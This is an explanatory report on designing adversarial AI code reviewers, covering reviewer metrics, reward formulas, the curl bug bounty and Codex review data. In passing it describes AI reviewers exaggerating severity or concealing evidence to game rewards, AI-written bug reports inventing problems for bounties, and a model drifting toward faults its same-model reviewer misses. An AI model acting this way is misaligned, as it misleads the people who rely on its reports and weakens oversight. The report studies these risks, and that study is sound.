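# Adversarial review of AI-generated code: designing a reviewer that is rewarded for finding faults

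## Code review and the second pass over AI-written code

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before the change goes into use. For decades the author and the reviewer were both people. AI models now write a large share of new code and often review it as well. An ordinary reviewer is asked to decide whether the code is good enough to accept, while an adversarial reviewer is asked to show what is wrong with it. This report uses "author" and "reviewer" for both people and models.

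### How a change enters a program

Programmers keep a program's source code in a repository, a shared store of every past version. To change the program, a programmer copies the current version into a branch, edits the code there, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open code, a pull request gathers the discussion, the history of edits, the results of automated checks, and the diff, which shows the lines added and removed (GitHub, *About pull requests*). A reviewer reads the diff, comments on particular lines, and then chooses one of three decisions: comment, approve or request changes (GitHub, *Pull request reviews*). Administrators can block merging until reviewers approve.

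Tests are the most important automated check. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter in a standard guide to software engineering, defines testing as verification on a finite set of cases chosen from a practically infinite number. A program can therefore pass its tests and still fail on an input nobody tried. A careful reader of the code can sometimes spot such an input.

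Google has published a detailed account of its code review practice. The author sends a change to one or more reviewers, who comment on the diff, and the author revises and resubmits it until a reviewer marks it "looks good to me". Google describes the primary goal as getting another engineer to consent to the change, and it encourages engineers to approve whatever improves the code rather than wait for something closer to perfect. This is sensible for a company that values review more for keeping code understandable than for catching errors, but it means a change can be approved without anybody having tried to make the code fail.

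### When a model writes the code

A coding agent is an AI model that can edit files, run commands and open pull requests by itself. Its most obvious effect is on speed. According to the software engineer Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026), review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents now write code faster than a senior engineer can read it, and human reading speed hasn't changed.

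The human reviewer's job has changed too. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Of those who answered the question, 71% said that their reviewing had moved toward higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees said that AI tools now remove many of the low-level problems. If so, a model may be the only reviewer that examines individual lines closely, and a weak one will let line-level faults through unnoticed. Developers who used AI for review also reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't, though this is only a correlation, and the people with the heaviest load may be the most likely to use AI.

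Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests in public GitHub records from January 2024 to April 2026 and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The same product wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269 (some pull requests received both). Copilot reviewed 95.7% of the Copilot pull requests that received any AI review, while Cursor reviewed none of its own. These counts are by product, and two products can run on the same underlying model, so they cannot show how often the author and the reviewer share blind spots.

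Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests in better-known repositories, those with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and agents alone had reviewed 59% of the rest. In repositories that contained both agent-written and human-written pull requests, the agent-written ones went without review slightly less often (29% against 35%), so people do not seem to neglect AI code in particular. But humans alone handled 8% of the reviewed agent-written changes, compared with 25% of the reviewed human-written ones.

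*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. Of the respondents, 47% said that their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Still, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of such code without following every detail, and only 26% were very confident that they understand it as thoroughly as code written by a person.

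CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in the finding that review is overwhelmed. The 47% is also hard to reconcile with a separate 2026 report from LeadDev, in which 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review, up from 17% a year before. The samples and questions differ, so the safest reading is that self-review is common but its precise rate is unknown. The sponsored survey's finding on escaped defects, the faults that get past review and reach users, may matter more. Only 22% of respondents said their organizations track them. The others have no direct way to find out whether their second pass works well or catches almost nothing.

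### Three activities under one name

Part of the difficulty is that "review" covers several activities. Software engineers noticed this long ago. IEEE's *Software reviews* describes a standard that separates management reviews, technical reviews, inspections, walkthroughs and audits, each with its own purpose. In a pull request, reviewers use the same comment box for three quite different activities.

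Three reviewers might comment differently on a function that computes the average of a product's ratings. The first checks conformity to existing rules and writes that the function's name breaks the team's naming rule. The second writes that a standard library already computes averages in one line. This is advice, which the author may decline because the code works either way. The third tries to show that the code fails, and writes that a product with no ratings makes the function divide by zero and crashes the page. Only the third comment is a claim about whether the program works, and anybody can settle it by loading a page for a product with no ratings.

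Google separates some review activities. Only specially trained engineers can approve code for conformity to a language's style, and reviewers can mark advisory comments "FYI". Elsewhere these activities are mixed, and fault-finding tends to get less attention. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft, and 44% of them ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing code. But when the researchers sorted 570 review comments by hand, only 78 (14%) concerned defects, while 165 (29%) concerned improvements such as readability. Most of the defects were small logic errors, and just five comments concerned security. One senior developer described reviews in which somebody had commented on the formatting and missed a security problem.

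The counts alone cannot rule out that the code had few defects. Based on their interviews, Bacchelli and Bird preferred the explanation that finding defects requires a deeper understanding of the change than any other kind of comment, so reviewers who are short of time write the easier comments. An AI reviewer told only to "review this code" can do the same, filling a page with remarks about naming without checking what happens when a list is empty.

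### Myers and the purpose of testing

The best-known statement of the idea that testers should try to make a program fail is in Glenford Myers's textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, first published in 1979. In a section called *The Psychology of Testing*, Myers listed programmers' usual definitions of testing, such as establishing confidence that a program does what it should, and called them upside-down. He defined testing instead as "the process of executing a program with the intent of finding errors."

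Myers argued that a tester's goal decides which inputs they choose. Because people are strongly goal-directed, a tester who wants to show that a program works will drift, without noticing, toward inputs that are unlikely to break it. His example in *The Art of Software Testing* is a program that reads three lengths and reports whether they form a scalene, isosceles or equilateral triangle. A tester who hopes to see it work tries 3, 4, 5 and then 5, 5, 5, while one who hopes to see it fail tries 1, 2, 3, which is not a triangle because the two short sides add up to exactly the length of the long one. A program can classify every real triangle correctly and still report 1, 2, 3 as scalene.

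Another of Myers's reasons was that people work badly at tasks they believe to be impossible. Nobody can demonstrate that a program of any size contains no errors, but a person can find some of them. He therefore wanted managers to stop calling a test "successful" when it finds nothing. If a patient feels ill and pays for laboratory tests that fail to locate the problem, he argued, nobody would call those tests a success.

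Myers also advised programmers not to test their own programs. In the third edition (Myers, 2012), the reasons are that a programmer who misread the requirements will probably carry the misreading into the tests, and that programmers do not really want to find errors in their own work. The first reason applies directly to a model that reviews its own code. The second is about people, though models may also be lenient toward output that resembles their own.

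Myers bases his argument on general remarks about psychology and on long experience. He did not give two groups of testers different goals and count what each found, so his claim about the stated goal is plausible advice that still needs an experiment, especially when the tester is a language model.

Testing also differs from reviewing in how suspicions get checked. Myers's tester can be as suspicious as he likes because he can run the program. He tries 1, 2, 3, and if the program rejects it, his suspicion was wrong and he has lost a few seconds. A reviewer often only reads. He can easily write "This may fail under heavy load" about good code, and nothing in the diff will disprove it. Mistaken suspicions can therefore do much more harm in review than in testing, so judging a reviewer means counting false alarms as well as missed faults.

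### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

A finding is a reviewer's claim that the code has a particular fault. Suppose the programmers of an online shop propose ten changes, four of them faulty, and a reviewer gives each a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

| Change | In truth | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accept discount codes | Faulty: one code works twice | 90 |
| 2. Export orders to a spreadsheet | Faulty: drops the last order | 80 |
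| 3. Round prices to the cent | Correct | 70 |
| 4. Replace the login library | Correct | 60 |
| 5. Show delivery dates | Faulty: a day off in some time zones | 55 |
| 6. Store copies of product images | Correct | 40 |
| 7. Let staff refund orders | Faulty: customers can do it too | 30 |
| 8. Rename a function | Correct | 20 |
| 9. Fix a spelling mistake | Correct | 10 |
| 10. Update the copyright year | Correct | 5 |

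The reporting threshold is how sure the reviewer must be before it reports a finding. With a threshold of 50, this reviewer reports changes 1 to 5. Three of the findings are real faults. The other two, on price rounding and the login library, are false alarms, meaning findings about code that is in fact correct. The refund change is a miss, a real fault that the reviewer lets through. Recall is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports, here three of four, or 75%. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that are real faults, here three of five, or 60%. (The example assumes that each finding on a faulty change names the right fault. A reviewer that flags the refund change over a variable name has produced a false alarm and a miss together.)

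The same reviewer gives very different results as the threshold moves:

| Threshold | Findings | False alarms | Misses | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 50 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 75% | 60% |
| 25 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 57% |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 100% | 40% |

The reviewer understands the code equally well in every row. In the bottom row it reports everything, which gives it perfect recall and requires no reading of the code.

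Discrimination is how well the reviewer tells faulty code from correct code, regardless of how readily it reports faults. One way to measure it is to pair every faulty change with every correct one and count how often the reviewer rates the faulty one as more suspicious. The four faulty and six correct changes make 24 pairs, and the reviewer ranks 19 of them correctly, or 79%. Guessing would give about 50%. The figure is the same in every row of the second table. If new instructions make a reviewer find more faults but also raise more false alarms, it may only have lowered its threshold, and a count of faults found will not show whether its discrimination improved.

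The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false alarm takes up a programmer's time and delays the change, which does harm of its own, but a miss can do far more. In the example, the refund hole is plainly the worst of the four faults and the one the reviewer rates least suspicious, yet recall counts it the same as a wrong delivery date.

Precision also depends on how common faults are, and four in ten is a lot. Suppose instead that four of 100 changes are faulty, and that the reviewer, with its threshold still at 50, still reports three of every four faulty changes and one of every three correct ones. It then produces three real findings and 32 false alarms. Recall is still 75%, but precision falls from 60% to about 9%.

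## What the reviewer is rewarded for

A reviewer's reporting threshold depends largely on what it gains by being right and loses by being wrong. Human reviewers stand to gain or lose pay and reputation, but for models "reward" has three meanings that are worth distinguishing.

### Three meanings of "reward"

A training signal is a score that a training procedure gives to a model's output and uses to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The resulting change to the model lasts. A stated goal is what the instructions ask for, such as "find the faults in this change". It doesn't change the model, and the next user can ask for something else. A selection metric is the figure that an operator, meaning the person or company running the reviewer, uses to choose or tune a reviewer. An operator might run three models with five sets of instructions on the same hundred pull requests and keep the combination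 that drew the fewest complaints.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained specifically to review code. The team traded precision against recall through written guidelines, which ranged from "only output the most critical and certain breaking issues" to sharing as many findings as possible. They also tracked how often authors changed their code after a comment.

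For human reviewers, pay and standing among colleagues work a little like a training signal, because a reviewer who is thanked for quick approvals learns to approve quickly. A manager's request is a stated goal, the kind Myers had in mind when he redefined testing. A target of ten reviews a day is a selection metric if the manager uses it to decide whom to promote. A person feels all of these at once, and someone whose manager asks for thorough reviews but promotes the fastest reviewers can see the conflict and usually knows which side matters more. A model may keep habits that scored well in training, but it receives no reward for a review once training is over.

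An operator can easily give a model reviewer conflicting incentives by accident. For example, the operator might tell the model to report every possible fault, then choose among versions by the share of comments that programmers act on. That measure favors versions that report fewer faults, so after a few rounds the version still in use will probably be one that follows the instructions loosely.

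### What a finding is worth

A sensible reward has to start from what a finding is worth to the people who receive it. Trębacz and colleagues wrote this down as a formula:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Let P be the chance that a finding is a real fault, so 1 − P is the chance that it isn't. S is the harm that a correct finding prevents, V is the effort of checking a finding, and F is the additional harm when a finding is wrong. V is subtracted for every finding, because a programmer has to check it before knowing whether it is right. F covers harms such as the programmer trying to repair code that already worked, or starting to skip the reviewer's comments.

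Reporting a finding is worthwhile when its value is above zero:

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F > 0

Collecting the terms that contain P gives P × (S + F) > V + F, and so

P > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose checking a finding takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. The reporting threshold then depends only on how much work a real finding would save.

| Work saved if the finding is real (S) | Report if the chance of being right is above |
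|---|---|
| 300 minutes | 9% |
| 100 minutes | 25% |
| 40 minutes | 50% |
| 20 minutes | 75% |
| 10 minutes | never worth reporting |

The bottom row shows why some correct comments do harm. If a finding saves no more time than it takes to check, it isn't worth reporting, even if it is certain to be correct. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of pointing out a typo in a code comment in a personal research notebook.

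The threshold for reporting a finding should therefore depend on its severity. In the online shop from the previous section, the reviewer gave a suspicion of 30 to the faulty refund change and 40 to the harmless one that stored copies of product images. Suppose those scores are percentages, and that the refund fault would take 300 minutes to clean up and the suspected image fault 40. Reporting the refund finding then saves 66 minutes on average, while reporting the image finding loses 6. No single suspicion threshold handles both correctly, because any threshold low enough to include the refund finding also includes the image finding.

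At 9%, though, a reviewer may be wrong ten times for each time it is right, and programmers will not put up with that for long. Trębacz and colleagues put precision ahead of recall because users bypass a noisy tool. If every false alarm makes programmers less likely to read the next warning, then F, the time lost to a false alarm, is far more than 20 minutes. With F at 200, the threshold for a 300-minute fault rises from 9% to 42%. Trębacz and colleagues give no figure for F, which is probably the hardest of the four quantities to estimate. They accept over-sensitive checkers during training, however, where no programmer reads the findings and both V and F are close to zero.

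Another weakness of the rule is that someone has to estimate how severe the suspected fault is. If the reviewer makes that estimate, it can get any doubtful finding reported by exaggerating the severity. For example, a finding with a 15% chance of being right falls short of the 50% threshold for a 40-minute fault, but it passes if the reviewer labels the fault a 300-minute one.

### Rewards that count one thing

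Reviewing has at least two parts, finding faults and leaving correct code alone. Economists have studied such jobs at least since *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which models work where a single task has several dimensions. Problems arise when the reward is one-sided, counting only faults found or only changes approved.

A reviewer rewarded for approvals will approve everything. Few teams would set up that reward on purpose, but a team that counts merged changes per week or praises fast turnaround comes close. Approving everything can even look accurate, because if 4 in 100 changes are faulty, a reviewer who approves every change without reading it is right 96% of the time.

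A reviewer rewarded for every finding will flag everything. Rewarding only the findings that turn out to be real changes little, because false alarms still carry no penalty. A reviewer who flags all ten of the shop's changes is rewarded for all four faults, exactly as a perfect reviewer would be. The programmers lose an afternoon to the six false alarms, but the reviewer's reward stays the same. V and F still exist, but they aren't deducted from that reward, so for the reviewer both are zero, which makes the threshold zero too.

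A metric can also reward a reviewer for staying silent. If an operator judges a reviewer only by the share of its comments that lead to a code change, a reviewer that comments once a month, about an obvious crash, scores 100%. The metric doesn't count the faults it let through.

The formula suggests a reward that avoids these problems, which is to score the reviewer by the time its findings save or waste for other people. A correct finding earns S − V and a wrong one loses V + F. For the 40-minute fault, the reviewer gains 30 points if it is right and loses 30 if it is wrong, so reporting breaks even at a 50% chance of being right. For the 300-minute fault, it gains 290 or loses 30, and the break-even chance is about 9%. Misses need no separate penalty, because a reviewer that doesn't report the refund hole gives up 290 points. The scheme depends on somebody other than the reviewer deciding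 afterward which findings were right and how severe they were, and that can be the most work.

### The curl bug bounty

The curl project ran into this problem. curl is a free program and code library that transfers data over the internet. It has about 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles, and a small team maintains it. From April 2019 the project offered a bug bounty, a cash reward to any outsider who reported a security vulnerability (a fault that an attacker could exploit). Outsiders submitted their reports through HackerOne, a website that runs such programs. They were reviewers in the sense used here, although they examined finished code rather than a proposed change.

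The bounty paid only for confirmed vulnerabilities. By the time it closed, it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 of them, an average of about $1,150. In its earlier years more than 15% of reports were confirmed, but in 2025 fewer than 5% were.

The bounty's terms had stayed one-sided throughout, but reports had become much quicker to write. Suppose a reporter values an hour at $20. When a convincing report took two working days, or $320 of time, writing one made sense only if it had at least a 28% chance of earning the $1,150. If a language model cuts the work to fifteen minutes, or $5 of time, a 1 in 230 chance is enough.

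Checking reports did not get easier in the same way. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), by curl's founder and lead maintainer, describes how maintainers do this work. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities.) Seven experienced maintainers received three or four reports a week. They could dismiss many quickly, but assessing a report took hours to several days and usually involved several of them. If the average was four person-hours per report, a 15% confirmation rate meant about 27 hours of checking for each real vulnerability, and a 5% rate meant 80.

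The project tried other remedies before ending the bounty on January 31, 2026. According to the news site LWN, which covered a talk by Stenberg in early 2026, he added a form on which reporters had to declare any use of AI. This worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting to it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

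Later events make the case a less clear demonstration of a one-sided reward. Reports dried up for a few weeks, but in March the project returned to HackerOne, still without offering money, and by April it was receiving reports at about double the 2025 rate. Their quality had also recovered. In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) and the posts around it, Stenberg put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, as good as before the flood, and wrote that worthless AI-written reports were "not a problem anymore". Almost every report now showed signs of AI help.

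Ending the bounty does not explain this improvement. Asked what the project had done differently, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered that it had changed nothing and that the tools had changed. The bounty does not fully explain the flood of reports either. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and their report volumes had stayed flat or declined slightly over the same four quarters. Money probably attracted bad reports to curl, but the quality of the tools seems to have mattered more, and the two effects cannot be separated in this case.

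Good reports were exhausting too. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, which Stenberg called possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The October release was due to fix 22 vulnerabilities. One was rated HIGH, the second-highest of curl's four severity levels, which the maintainers had used only twice since 2021.

The project then began to sort findings by severity. Since October 26, reporters must post anything rated LOW or MEDIUM on the public issue tracker, where outsiders can help assess it, and only more serious reports stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, estimated that over 90% of recent submissions fell below HIGH. He thought there was little risk of a reporter underrating a serious vulnerability and posting it publicly by mistake, because researchers basically never understate a problem. In the talk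 that LWN covered, he said they had labeled every report critical when they could earn money from it. They still don't underrate problems without that incentive, perhaps because a confirmed CVE carries some standing in the security field.

In November curl received findings from an automated reviewer that could not earn a bounty. OSS-Scanner, a service from the AI company Anthropic, scans open-source code for vulnerabilities, and its first message to curl listed 45 of them. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was backward, since the proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding warned about. The findings had a precision of 91% as claims that something was wrong with the code, but 11% as claims about vulnerabilities, which is how the scanner presented them. Stenberg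 considered the reports high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". He also noted that curl had recently raised its own bar for the LOW rating.

Most of these bugs involved situations no user had encountered, and many reports were far too long. So S was small and V was large, and at that end of the threshold table even a 91% chance of being right doesn't justify a report. Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

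A finder who reports repeatedly has more to lose. AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security analysis, says it sent curl 29 findings in August and the project accepted 28 as valid. These figures come from a press release, and the company naturally chose its best ones, but the release also includes a warm endorsement from Stenberg, who had asked the company to review all of curl. He praises the skilled people behind its AI as well as the findings. A company in that position loses some reputation with every false alarm, which is roughly the penalty of V + F that the bounty never imposed.

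### Paying two sides

Under the reward sketched earlier, one reviewer has to weigh both kinds of mistake. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued that an employer can do better by hiring separate parties to argue opposite sides, as prosecutors and defense lawyers do in court. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate the argument and build on it in *Sequential Advocacy*. The argument has five steps.

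1. A good decision needs evidence both for and against, and the decision maker has to hire others to look for it.
2. Looking takes effort, and the decision maker cannot verify how much effort anyone made.
3. The decision maker can see the evidence, but cannot prove to an outsider, such as a court enforcing the contract, what it was worth. The decision itself is plain to everybody. Pay must therefore depend on the decision.
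4. Evidence for and evidence against cancel out. An investigator who finds both leaves the decision where it would have been if he had found nothing.
5. A single investigator therefore has little reason to look on both sides. Two advocates, each of whom earns money only when the decision goes their way, both have a reason to look.

For example, suppose the owners of the shop must expand a feature, withdraw it or leave it alone. Evidence that customers like it favors expanding it, and evidence that it leaks data favors withdrawing it. If the owners have both kinds of evidence or neither, they leave it alone. Searching for one kind costs $30 of effort and finds evidence a quarter of the time.

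An advocate for withdrawal wins only if he finds something and his opponent doesn't, which happens 3 times in 16 (1/4 × 3/4). A $160 prize for winning is therefore worth $30 to him on average, which just covers the cost of his effort. The same holds for his opponent, so the owners pay $60 on average for both searches.

Now suppose a single investigator gets $160 whenever the owners either expand or withdraw. If he looks on one side only, he expects $40 for $30 of effort. If he looks on both, he expects $60 for $60 of effort, because the two pieces of evidence sometimes cancel and he earns nothing. He'll therefore look on only one side. Raising the prize doesn't fix this if he can search one side at a time, since after a first success more searching can only cost him money. Paying him when nothing changes is no better, because he could then collect by doing nothing.

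Beniers and colleagues add an analysis of timing that suits code review. When two advocates search at the same time and one finds something early, the other may give up because the decision has already moved away from his side. The employer can keep him searching by also paying when the decision stays as it is, but this partly pays for idleness. If the advocates take turns, the employer can set the second one's pay after seeing what the first one found. If the first succeeded, the second earns money by returning the decision to where it started. This costs the employer nothing extra, though it takes longer or yields less evidence. In a pull request, the author has already made a case before the reviewer begins, so the reviewer could be rewarded for overturning that case, and a critic for overturning the reviewer's finding.

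A laboratory study with 474 subjects, described in Kusterer's *Incentive provision with multiple tasks and multiple agents* (2014), supports part of the argument. Some employers hired one worker for two tasks and others hired two workers, and in half of the groups effort on one task reduced the chance of success on the other. As the theory predicts, single workers with conflicting tasks did both tasks significantly less often than workers in the other groups. The published version, *Conflicting Tasks and Moral Hazard* (2011), also reports this result. Yet employers with conflicting tasks earned slightly more on average with one worker than with two, because enough single workers reciprocated a generous wage by working on both tasks. The subjects were not searching for evidence, so the study tests the problem of conflicting tasks more than it tests advocacy as a remedy.

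### Concealment, invention and the judge

Beniers and colleagues assume that nobody can hide or forge evidence, but reviewers can do both. A reviewer hunting for faults may suspect that a function crashes on an empty list, then notice that every part of the program checks for empty lists before calling it, and report the crash anyway. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) model advisers who disagree with the person they advise, and find that an adviser who disagrees more works harder to find information but reveals less of it.

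The usual protection against concealment is an opponent, who has a reason to mention what the reviewer leaves out, such as the checks for empty lists. In many setups, the author is a coding agent that accepts whatever the reviewer says, so nobody corrects the reviewer's bias. Opponents must also be roughly equal in strength. Kusterer analyzes a merger case in which the companies have much more to gain than the regulator. The regulator may then stop searching altogether, leaving the judge to hear only one side. Letting the judge consider fewer questions can get the regulator to search again. A reviewer with a small budget and a very large code change to review may be in a similar position, and smaller changes would then help it more than stronger instructions.

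Economists disagree about whether bias makes advisers more diligent. *Producing and Manipulating Information* finds that unbiased advisers put in the most effort, and that manipulation stops only when adviser and decision maker want the same thing. *Partisan Advocates* finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents, in an analysis that also covers contracts paying for the information itself. These results come from models with different assumptions, so they can't settle which kind of adviser a particular team should want.

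Invented evidence is a more serious problem for code review. In the economists' account, nobody can make a false claim, but false claims were the main difficulty at curl. Their decision maker also reads the evidence without time or effort, whereas curl relied on seven people, who eventually stopped accepting reports for a month. Two advocates produce more material to judge than one reviewer does, so a team that adopts advocacy because it lacks time to review code may also lack time to judge the arguments.

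Code also has an advantage over courtrooms. Anyone can run an input that a reviewer says will crash the program, so the employer can reward the reviewer for that evidence directly, which makes the third step of the argument much weaker. The fourth step is weaker too, because the author can fix a proven crash and keep a useful feature, so the two don't cancel out. For faults like these, a single reviewer with a two-sided reward may be enough. Advocacy is more promising for questions that no test can settle, such as whether a design will be hard to maintain, or whether an odd combination of settings is a vulnerability or just a bug. The dispute over OSS-Scanner's 36 ordinary bugs was of this kind.

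### Reviewers that nobody pays

The argument for advocates is about people who dislike effort and want money. A model can work for only so long and may stop looking too early, but wages don't affect either. How far the argument applies to a model depends on which meaning of "reward" is intended.

The comparison with a hired investigator applies best to the training signal. If training rewards a single model for reaching the right overall verdict, evidence for and against the code can cancel out, much as it does for the investigator, and the model may learn to search one side and stop. A trainer can avoid this by scoring the evidence itself wherever a test can confirm it.

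Incentive theory applies least well when the reviewer's goal is only stated in its instructions. Telling one model to argue against the code and another to defend it does not reward either for winning. The instructions may still change what each model looks for, as Myers expected of human testers, but incentive theory does not cover that effect.

A team that runs a fault-finding model against a defending one can easily overlook the metric used to select them. If the team tuned both models by how often programmers agreed with them, it would over time favor versions whose arguments match what programmers already believe, and the two models would disagree less and less.

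## Reviewing for throughput and reviewing for reliability

The threshold formula adds up the burdens of a finding as if they all fell on one person. In a real team they fall on different people at different times. Reviewing for throughput aims to get acceptable changes into use quickly. The author and the reviewer feel any delay the same day, because the author has to wait and the reviewer has to put down their own work to read somebody else's. Reviewing for reliability aims to keep faults out of use. An escaped fault does its harm after the day of the merge, often to a customer, a support worker or an on-call engineer who never saw the change.

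Suppose the online shop merges 100 changes a month, and reading each one for an extra half hour would catch one more serious fault. The extra reading would take 50 hours. Cleaning up the fault would take 80 hours, 60 of them from support and accounting staff. The reading would therefore save the shop 30 hours overall, but the programmers, who decide how carefully to read, would spend 50 hours to save themselves 20.

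### Targets and approvals

Throughput is also easier to measure than reliability. Managers can track time to merge, changes reviewed per day or merged changes per engineer, and all of these improve as soon as a reviewer approves a change. Asking the author a question starts another round of review and delays the merge. A reviewer with two hours for ten changes has 12 minutes for each. Finding a bug that lets customers issue their own refunds might take 40 minutes, because the reviewer has to trace every route to the refund function, and the number of changes reviewed that day doesn't reflect whether anyone did this.

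*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company that set such a target. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

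| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention, and they handled the extra reviews by approving them without comment.

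The target itself may not have caused the thinner reviews. He and colleagues found that output barely changed when the officer announced the target and rose as each developer adopted AI tools, so the extra changes could have led to thinner reviews even at a company without a target. But the target defined success as merged changes, a count that did not show that reviews were getting thinner. Allowing for size, individual AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month.

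Review has thinned in a similar way at other organizations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. Among pull requests without traceable AI use, the share that got a human review held at about 80% throughout. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 rate on those changes and to 36% on changes that used AI. Part of the fall may come from longer changes rather than less careful reviewing, but a manager who tracked only review coverage would have seen almost no difference.

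*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in open-source projects, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had dropped toward the roughly 14% typical of human-written ones. Agent-written changes still merged several times faster and drew less discussion. For 40.1% of them, the only person who looked was the developer who had started the agent, against 21.5% for human-written changes. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. The researchers call both choices defensible.

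None of this research compared reviewers given a quota with reviewers given none, so the effect of a personal target is inferred from how the counts work. Model reviewers may be open to the same pressure, since in one experiment, covered in the next section, they found fewer faults when reminded about pipeline speed. A team can also accept the delay. In Honeycomb's *Embracing the Code Review Bottleneck*, an engineer reports that a team that did so kept its pace and its members learned more about each other's work, though this is one team's account of itself.

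### What a revert rate leaves out

In the study of the doubling target, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo a merged change, declined slightly. The author of an AI-written change was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the next 7 or 14 days. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is a fair but narrow reading.

A team reverts a change only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to that change, and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. The shop's discount code that works twice would not lead to a revert, because no page crashes, the loss appears in the accounts months later, and a programmer then fixes the code with a two-line patch. AI may make repair more attractive than reverting by making patches easy to write, in which case the revert rate would fall even if the code got no better.

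He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so the revert rate fell even though there was more broken code to undo. They also found that AI-labeled changes were much less likely to be reverts, but this describes who writes reverts and has little to do with whose code was reverted. They add that the AI label may go to safer changes, and that reverts don't capture defects, incidents or poor maintainability.

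Counts of incidents, meaning failures that disrupt users, can look very different from revert rates. Osmani cites figures from Faros AI, which sells analytics to engineering departments and tracked 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high AI adoption. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, and median review duration by 441.5%. This is vendor data from other companies, and the teams that adopted the most AI may have changed in other ways, so it doesn't contradict the flat revert rate, but it is a reason not to use that rate alone.

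Vercel, a web-hosting company, ran into the same limit when it let an AI agent approve low-risk pull requests in its largest repository. Nobody reverted any of the 671 that skipped human review, which puts the true revert rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. That is reassuring about reverts, but an automatic classifier had already picked those changes as the least likely to cause trouble, and programmers tend to patch faults in low-risk changes rather than revert the changes.

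### OpenAI's reviewer puts precision first

As people read less of the code, the design of automated reviewers matters more. OpenAI's reviewer, part of its Codex coding product, is tuned to make few, accurate comments. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as every pull request within OpenAI.

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Developers changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. The gap could mean that the reviewer is less often right about code from a model like itself. It could also mean that people who delegated a whole change know it less well and dismiss comments they cannot judge.

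OpenAI considers the two figures similar and takes them as a sign that oversight is holding up, since the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. But an action rate doesn't count the faults a reviewer misses. If the model drifted toward writing faults that its reviewer doesn't notice, the remaining comments would look as useful as before.

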